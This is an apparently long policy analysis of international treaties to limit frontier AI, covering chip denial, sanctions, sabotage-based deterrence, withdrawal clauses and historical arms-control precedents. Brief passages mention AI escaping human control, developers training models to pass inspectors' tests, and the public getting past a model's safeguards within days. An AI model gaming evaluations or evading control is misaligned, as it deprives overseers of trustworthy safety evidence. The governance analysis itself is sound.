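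Chip denial has an advantage over the climate club, because a few governments can impose it. An advanced AI chip passes through so few companies that the United States could block most sales by itself, and it already does so to hold China back. But the existing controls weaken the threat of denial as a way to bring China into an agreement, because China has less to lose by refusing to sign if it has already lost access. The United States would have to offer to restore some of that access. Belfield presents this as an improvement on the current controls, because China would at least have a way to earn advanced chips.

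Denying a country further chips does not affect the ones it already has. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would need a valid licence to run certain computations, under rules that a group of states could set. A country that left the agreement could no longer run those computations on its chips once the licence expired. Governments would have to specify such features with a treaty in mind, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, national regulators and treaty inspectors need quite different things from the hardware.

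### Sanctions under the Scher draft

The Scher draft goes further than the other two proposals. It would allow only members to own or operate chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop an outsider's project. These would start with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting it. Outsiders that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

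The United States and China would have to do most of the enforcing. Sanctions would cost their exporters and consumers money, and might not succeed. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott counted 40 successes among 115 uses of economic sanctions in the twentieth century. When the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in 1997, he accepted only five as successes. Both counts may understate the value of sanctions, because countries don't need to impose them when the threat is enough.

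Suppose a government thinks an outsider's project adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, which it values at −1,000. Stopping the project is then worth 10 to that government. If sanctions would leave it worse off by 5 and are sure to work, it should impose them. If they work only a third of the time, they are worth 3.3, and it should not. A government that put the added risk at 0.2 percentage points would value stopping the project at only 2, so it would not impose even sanctions that always worked. Outsiders therefore have reason to believe a threat of sanctions only if the enforcers fear the danger enough to carry it out. Each of the two main enforcers would also prefer the other to bear the burden.

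| Measure | Who bears the cost | When it pays to carry out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban (Trager and colleagues) | Members' consumers and businesses | When the outsider's products are easy to replace, or a member would lose its own certification |
| Chip denial (Belfield) | Chip makers and their suppliers | When other buyers want the chips |
| Sanctions (Scher and colleagues) | Firms and consumers that trade with the outsider | When the enforcers see a large danger and expect sanctions to work |

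### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think only a threat worse than sanctions would stop a determined state. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that major powers could restrain one another this way even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals, whether it lost control of the system or used it to dominate them. The rivals would disrupt the project, covertly if possible and by force as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to begin.

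Their argument assumes that rivals can see such a project coming, that disrupting it is much easier than protecting it, and that both sides understand this. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider the first two assumptions plausible while frontier training requires thousands of chips, but they warn that this may change. The arrangement also requires a project to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, but open enough for rival governments to watch and interfere with it.

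The parties may also misjudge each other's limits. Suppose a state would lose 20 units by attacking a rival, including the danger of a wider war, and 100 units if the rival succeeded. It should attack once it thinks the rival's chance of success is above 20%. If the rival believes the limit is 50%, it may continue until its chance is 30% and provoke an attack it thought it could avoid.

A clear line would help, but it is hard to draw. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people, but foreign spies would struggle to tell the two apart. Even METR's evaluators inside Anthropic had trouble interpreting the evidence.

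An attack could also escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better security might make covert sabotage impossible, leaving physical attack as the only credible threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Katzke and Futerman argue that milder options, such as conventional weapons or cyberattacks, might make an attack more likely, because a government may think, perhaps wrongly, that it can use them without provoking full-scale retaliation.

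Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing a situation that is already emerging, and are not calling for attacks. To reduce the danger, they want governments to state in advance how they would respond to specific actions, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also recommend inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake, and an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. They think the standoff should be temporary, and that the fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept verification.

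These measures would make a mistaken attack less likely. But governments that could agree on inspections, limits on fortification and what counts as a dangerous project would already have much of a treaty. Fear of sabotage could help persuade them to negotiate a treaty, but it is a poor substitute for one.

Members might find it easier to threaten a small outsider that could not hit back, but even a successful attack can make the problem worse. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme. An AI developer that expected an attack could likewise divide its work among small hidden sites that would be harder for inspectors to find.

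### How many founders, and for how long?

Each measure requires a different group of founding members. Import bans need most of the world's large markets, chip denial needs the main chip-making states, and a halt needs at least the United States and China. An agreement that combined a halt with chip denial could therefore start with those two plus Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state, but Taiwan could join under another status, just as it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory.

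Without China, the other five could still keep most advanced chips from a haven. But China could sell its own chips to the countries the others had cut off. Existing export-control groups have "no undercut" policies to stop a buyer refused by one member from going to another, but these policies don't bind suppliers outside the group.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and admit others later. This would be quicker, and reluctant states might accept a broader agreement if they thought a small club would go ahead without them. But latecomers would have to follow rules they had no part in writing, which would give them a reason to question the club's legitimacy.

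Waiting too long would also weaken the founders' power over outsiders, because each additional country that can make good chips is another that the founders have to bring in. In 2024 Belfield thought that rivals were years, if not decades, from an independent supply of advanced chips. Huawei already makes AI chips in China, but Moonshot reportedly feared losing rented American chips in November 2026, which suggests that Chinese supply was still inadequate.

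Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips an outsider needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing required to train a model of a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the limits in their draft would quickly become outdated:

| Years after signing | Training compute that does the work of 10²⁶ operations at signing | H100s that do the work of 16 at signing |
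|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 0.07 |

Five years after the agreement was signed, an outsider with a thousand H100s running at half capacity could do in under ten days what would have taken about six years when it was signed. The founders could easily keep a haven from buying 100,000 chips, but stopping smugglers from supplying it with a thousand would be much harder.

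How much members can achieve by denying chips to an outsider depends on the agreement. If members only slowed AI development, the outsider would still have to catch up with a moving frontier, and a shortage of chips could keep it behind for many years. If they halted development, the outsider would only have to reach the level at which they stopped. Denying it chips would then mainly delay it, unless members could also slow the spread of better algorithms.

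### Who would control such a regime?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons, and many of the other members feel cheated. Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement modelled on that treaty could provoke the same complaint, because some countries would decide who may have a technology they continue to develop themselves.

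This objection is weaker against a halt, which would bind the leaders too, though they would still keep the strongest existing models and most of the chips. The Scher draft proposes an executive council on which the United States and China could each veto any change. Scher and colleagues think a small council could respond faster and would reflect which countries hold power. But if the council had to approve action against an outsider, either country could protect a friend, while countries without a powerful friend would face the full penalty.

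The international campaign against money laundering suggests that such a system might work unevenly. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for Trager and colleagues' proposal, has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It can put countries with weak controls on its "grey list". Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. But the United States has never been on the list, even though the task force rated it non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership in 2016.

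Poorer states might fail an AI certification only because they could not afford a competent regulator. They would then lose access to technology that could improve their medicine and schools, although they had done little to create the danger. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues would have the international organisation monitor firms on behalf of any state that asked, help states build their own regulators, and share safe AI technology. They would also give countries without frontier AI seats on the board. There is a precedent in aviation, where experts from four countries went to Kyrgyzstan to train its staff after a 2016 audit, and the country resolved the safety concern.

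Such help would make the system fairer, but it would not satisfy a state that wanted to build frontier AI itself. Members could defend refusing such a state if they accepted the same limit. Otherwise, they would have to show that their own projects were safer, and outsiders would have little reason to believe them.

The members could also abuse the regime. The Scher draft treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a country that trained an oversized medical model could face measures meant for a threat to humanity. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the thresholds for up to 30 days without waiting for the council's approval. Inspectors would also track where chips are and what AI researchers work on, and an authoritarian government could use that information against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply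 that superintelligence built without an agreement might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose shared control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards.

That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. It is less persuasive to a reader who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because the surveillance would begin at once and the danger it is meant to prevent might never arrive. Both readers have reason to worry about chips that need a licence from a group of states. Members could switch the chips off to stop a dangerous training run, but they could also threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or territory.

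Designers could limit this power. Petrie and colleagues consider chips on which certain workloads could never be blocked, which might let a hospital keep running its models whatever its government had done. The treaty could also require the consent of some countries without frontier AI before members cut anyone off. But an outsider might misuse chips that nobody could switch off, and a vote among more countries would take longer, giving a dangerous project more time to continue.

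## What makes agreements end, and can their terms prevent it?

Even an agreement that every important country has joined may stop suiting one of them. A country that was behind may catch up and want better terms, or an outsider may begin to threaten the members' position. Years without a disaster may persuade people that the danger was exaggerated, even if the limits prevented one. Voters may also elect a government that opposes the agreement. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden, and gave notice of withdrawal again in 2025 after Trump returned to office.

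Ending an agreement is sometimes right, for example if researchers learn to make advanced AI safe. The worry is that a member will leave while the danger remains.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states may fight even when both know exactly how strong they are and neither is especially greedy. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later, and no higher authority can hold it to today's terms. Its declining rival may therefore attack now to avoid a worse peace later. Inspections do not solve this commitment problem, since neither side is hiding anything.

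Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so fast that the savings from avoiding a fight can't compensate the side losing power. In his simplest case, a fight destroys a fraction *d* of everything the two sides are dividing, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If the declining side is patient enough, it will fight now when Δ × (1 − *d*) is greater than *d*.

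Suppose a leader and a follower share AI benefits worth 1 unit a year. Either can break their agreement and start a contest whose winner takes all the benefits from then on, but the contest permanently destroys 20% of them. The follower would have a 30% chance of winning a contest today and a 60% chance from next year.

If the leader breaks the agreement now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a year. If it waits, the follower could get 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, by breaking the agreement itself, and so will demand at least that much, leaving the leader no more than 0.52. Both would prefer a permanent 65–35 split to a contest today, which is worth only 0.24 to the follower. But the leader could not trust the follower to accept 0.35 next year, when the follower could get 0.48 by breaking the agreement.

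The leader's choice depends on how fast the follower catches up. The table assumes that the leader values each year 95% as much as the one before, and that the follower lets the leader keep all the benefits until it has caught up, which is the most the follower could offer.

| What the leader does | Leader's average yearly payoff, after discounting |
|---|---|
| Breaks the agreement now | 0.56 |
| Waits, and the follower's chance rises to 60% in one year | 0.54 |
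| Waits, and it rises to 60% in three equal yearly steps | 0.59 |
| Waits, and it rises only to 50%, in one year | 0.62 |

A more destructive contest would also protect the agreement. If the contest destroyed 30% of the benefits, breaking the agreement now would be worth 0.49 to the leader, and waiting would be worth about 0.60 even if the follower reached 60% in a year.

German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies his argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that a state would attack its rival before the rival could build it.

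A rising state can sometimes make itself safer by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A state that is behind in AI could similarly put some of its new chips under joint control, though it would then catch up more slowly.

### How existing treaties let members leave

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties. None of the treaties defined in advance a measure of success that would end it. The terms mostly set out how a member could leave before the treaty had succeeded.

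| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice required | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
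| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | Nobody |
| New START, on nuclear weapons (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty itself requires three.)

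Exit terms vary widely between treaties. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while a state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep applying it to existing investments for 20 years (Huikuri 2023).

States can violate a treaty without leaving it. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that Moscow had violated it. Finke expects members of an AI agreement to be more likely to cheat if they cannot lawfully withdraw.

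### Deciding when to relax a limit

Finke imagines a cap on training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO, that the parties raise in steps. Before each step, they would check whether some agreed condition had been met. Finke grades the possible conditions on four criteria, listed here from most to least important:

- Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
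- Sovereignty: whether a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- Verifiability: whether all parties can tell when the condition has been met.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed term runs out | Low | Medium | High | High |
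| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety and society's preparations have progressed | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties will choose a condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but concedes that a quiet period under the limits might reveal little about what would happen without them.

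Expert consensus is one way to judge progress in safety. A council of scientists could estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the limits. But governments might disagree with the council about how much risk is acceptable, or care more about unemployment. The council could instead look for specific achievements, such as a mathematical proof that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs, or a full explanation of how a capable model arrives at its answers.

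Practical tests are easier to run but can make a model seem safer than it is. In one case Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

A joint project could slow down without losing to a competitor, but it would still have to decide when to proceed. If proceeding required a certain country's participation, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to take part.

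Finke recommends postponing the choice by applying limits for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

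Under this plan, governments don't have to define safety before they understand it. However, because an extension needs agreement, a member that gains from an unregulated race could end the limits by rejecting every proposal. If the limits instead continued until members agreed to relax them, any member that wanted to keep them could block a change, and fewer governments would sign on those terms. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide if unanimity looks unlikely. This would give a single objector less power, but governments would argue over who belongs in the group.

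### Why four months' notice?

Finke's withdrawal clause mainly protects members against outsiders. If a country that never signed the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre, members need to be free to respond before it overtakes them. The fastest frontier data centre completed so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one is expected to take 12, so Finke set the notice period at four months. That is fairly short, since about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

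The calculation assumes that the limit is close to what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Under a limit as low as the Scher draft's, an outsider would need only a small building, so by the same reasoning four months would be too long. If members could monitor chips well enough to predict or stop an outsider's project, they could accept a longer period.

Four months may also be too short for the remaining members to respond to a withdrawal. Members could require a year's notice in general, but only four months when inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to the limit. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

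### Japan and the naval treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships, against 525,000 each for the United States and Britain. In return, all three agreed not to build new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American navy to fight near Japan. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) explains that the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines.

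A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also covered smaller warships. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, it gave Japan about 70% of American strength in these ships overall. The United States agreed to finish its heavy cruisers slowly, so Japan would have 72% of American strength in that class in 1935 and a declining share afterward. The next conference was also due in 1935, when Japan would have the most to lose by waiting.

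Japan demanded equal limits for all three navies and, when it could not get them, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security rather than equal fleets. He pointed out that two years remained for negotiation. Japan's delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

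The clearest winners from Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties were the Japanese admirals who had opposed the limits since 1922. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes strong opposition among officers on the naval general staff, and *Return to great power competition* traces the navy's public relations campaign throughout the period. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that leaving made strategic sense for the navy as an institution, but that civilian leaders should have overruled it. Those leaders were in a weak position to do so. Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who pushed the London treaty through, died after a gunman shot him in 1930.

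American and British leaders also accepted the treaty's end calmly, because they expected to win a race. The United States became free to fortify its islands and then built far more ships than Japan could. Many Japanese who lived through the war later concluded that their country had grown relatively stronger under the limits.

Better exit terms would probably not have saved the Washington Naval Treaty. Its text (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) already let any member call a conference if its security needs changed, and scheduled a review of new technology after eight years. The long notice period gave the other members time to prepare, but in 1936 the United States still did not plan to reach even its permitted strength until 1942. Equal limits might have kept Japan in, but the United States and Britain thought they would make Japan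 too powerful in East Asia.

### The United States and missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could hope to attack and escape retaliation. Either could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its "supreme interests" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*). President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. PBS (2001) reported that an interceptor had hit its target in a test just over a week before the notice.

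The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty benefited American supporters of missile defence and the companies that built the interceptors. It is less clear that the country as a whole gained. The United States began deploying a limited system in 2004, but Russia abandoned the START II treaty, which would have banned multiple warheads on its land-based missiles, and later developed weapons designed to get past American defences. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin accepted that the withdrawal was lawful but called it a mistake. He said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russian missiles could already penetrate such defences.

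Each country judged for itself whether its supreme interests were in danger, so the clause did little to prevent withdrawal. A longer notice period would only have delayed it. An amendment allowing small defences against small arsenals might have helped more. The Clinton administration asked for one, but Russia refused. By 2001 the Bush administration wanted more freedom than a narrow amendment would have given it.

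### North Korea and the bomb

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the original notice period remained. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members have never accepted the withdrawal as valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

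The North Korean government gained a deterrent against invasion but came under heavy sanctions, and its neighbours became less safe. A rule that a suspended withdrawal notice must start again would have delayed the withdrawal by three months. That would probably not have changed the outcome, because North Korea had already expelled the inspectors and the UN Security Council imposed no penalty in 2003.

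In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that states remain responsible for violations they committed before leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment. That right would have done little against North Korea, which had itself built the reactor that made its plutonium. Members of an AI agreement could not take back model weights they had shared.

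With North Korea, a better bargain might have achieved more than a better exit clause. Under a 1994 deal, the country froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

### Easy exit helps states join and prepare to leave

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that a right to leave can attract members because it insures them against a change in circumstances or the departure of others. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to a state if conditions stay the same but −10 if they change, and the chance of change is 20%. If the state could never leave, membership would be worth −0.4 on average, so it would refuse to join. If it could leave after losing only 3, membership would be worth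 1 on average.

A long notice period is meant to stop states from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage, but a state can prepare before it gives notice. It could lawfully stockpile chips for permitted uses, hire researchers and plan a large training run. Its rivals would then have four months to match preparations that had taken a year. If they suspected this, they would prepare too, and every state would be ready to race before any had chosen to. A fixed term has the same weakness, because developers who expect the limits to expire can prepare for that date.

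Members could make leaving less rewarding by keeping inspectors in a departing country for a year after the limits on it ended, much as the Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect investments made before a member withdrew. A government with nothing to hide might accept this when it joined, but one that wanted to leave could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did.

### How race beneficiaries could manipulate the conditions

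A company that would profit from faster development has a reason to meet the wording of a condition for relaxing limits, even if AI has not become safer. It could train models for the tests that inspectors used, pay for research that supported relaxing the limits, or offer jobs to members of the expert council. If the condition were that no incidents occur, the company could settle claims quietly and blame users for any incidents that became public. It could probably make that argument often, since a database cited by Finke lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors.

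Those who want to keep the limits could cheat too, for example by causing incidents on purpose. A council could reduce both problems by choosing tests shortly before using them, hiring competing teams to attack the models, and requiring several independent kinds of evidence. These precautions would not help if the governments appointing the council had already decided what they wanted it to find.

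### Renegotiation, reserve capacity and gradual limits

Scheduled renegotiation gives a rising state a reason to wait for better terms instead of breaking the current ones. It works best if members agree roughly how the terms will change. A follower might start with 35% of the permitted compute and receive 45% after ten years if it complied. But each conference also gives opponents of the agreement a date to organize their campaign around, as the Japanese navy did.

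Reserve capacity, such as idle chips, and chips that report violations without blocking them would both let members respond quickly if somebody left. But reserves can be dangerous if the first side to use them gets a large advantage. Under Powell's analysis of surprise attacks, if a contest would destroy 20% of the benefits and moving first gives a 60% chance of winning, against 40% for moving second, some divisions of the benefits are still safe from attack, but none are if the chances are 65% and 35%. Storing the reserves where other members could watch them would reduce the advantage of moving first.

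Raising a limit gradually reduces the advantage of being ready on the day it changes. Suppose members wanted to raise a cap on training from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations over five years. A single increase at the end would allow a hundredfold jump overnight, while five equal yearly steps would each multiply the cap by about 2.5. Members could study the models trained at each step and cancel the next one if they found a serious problem. Slow steps would also give the leader more time to benefit from the agreement before the follower caught up. In the earlier example, that was enough to stop the leader from breaking the agreement. But the follower would have to accept the delay, and it could still leave if it thought it would catch up sooner on its own.
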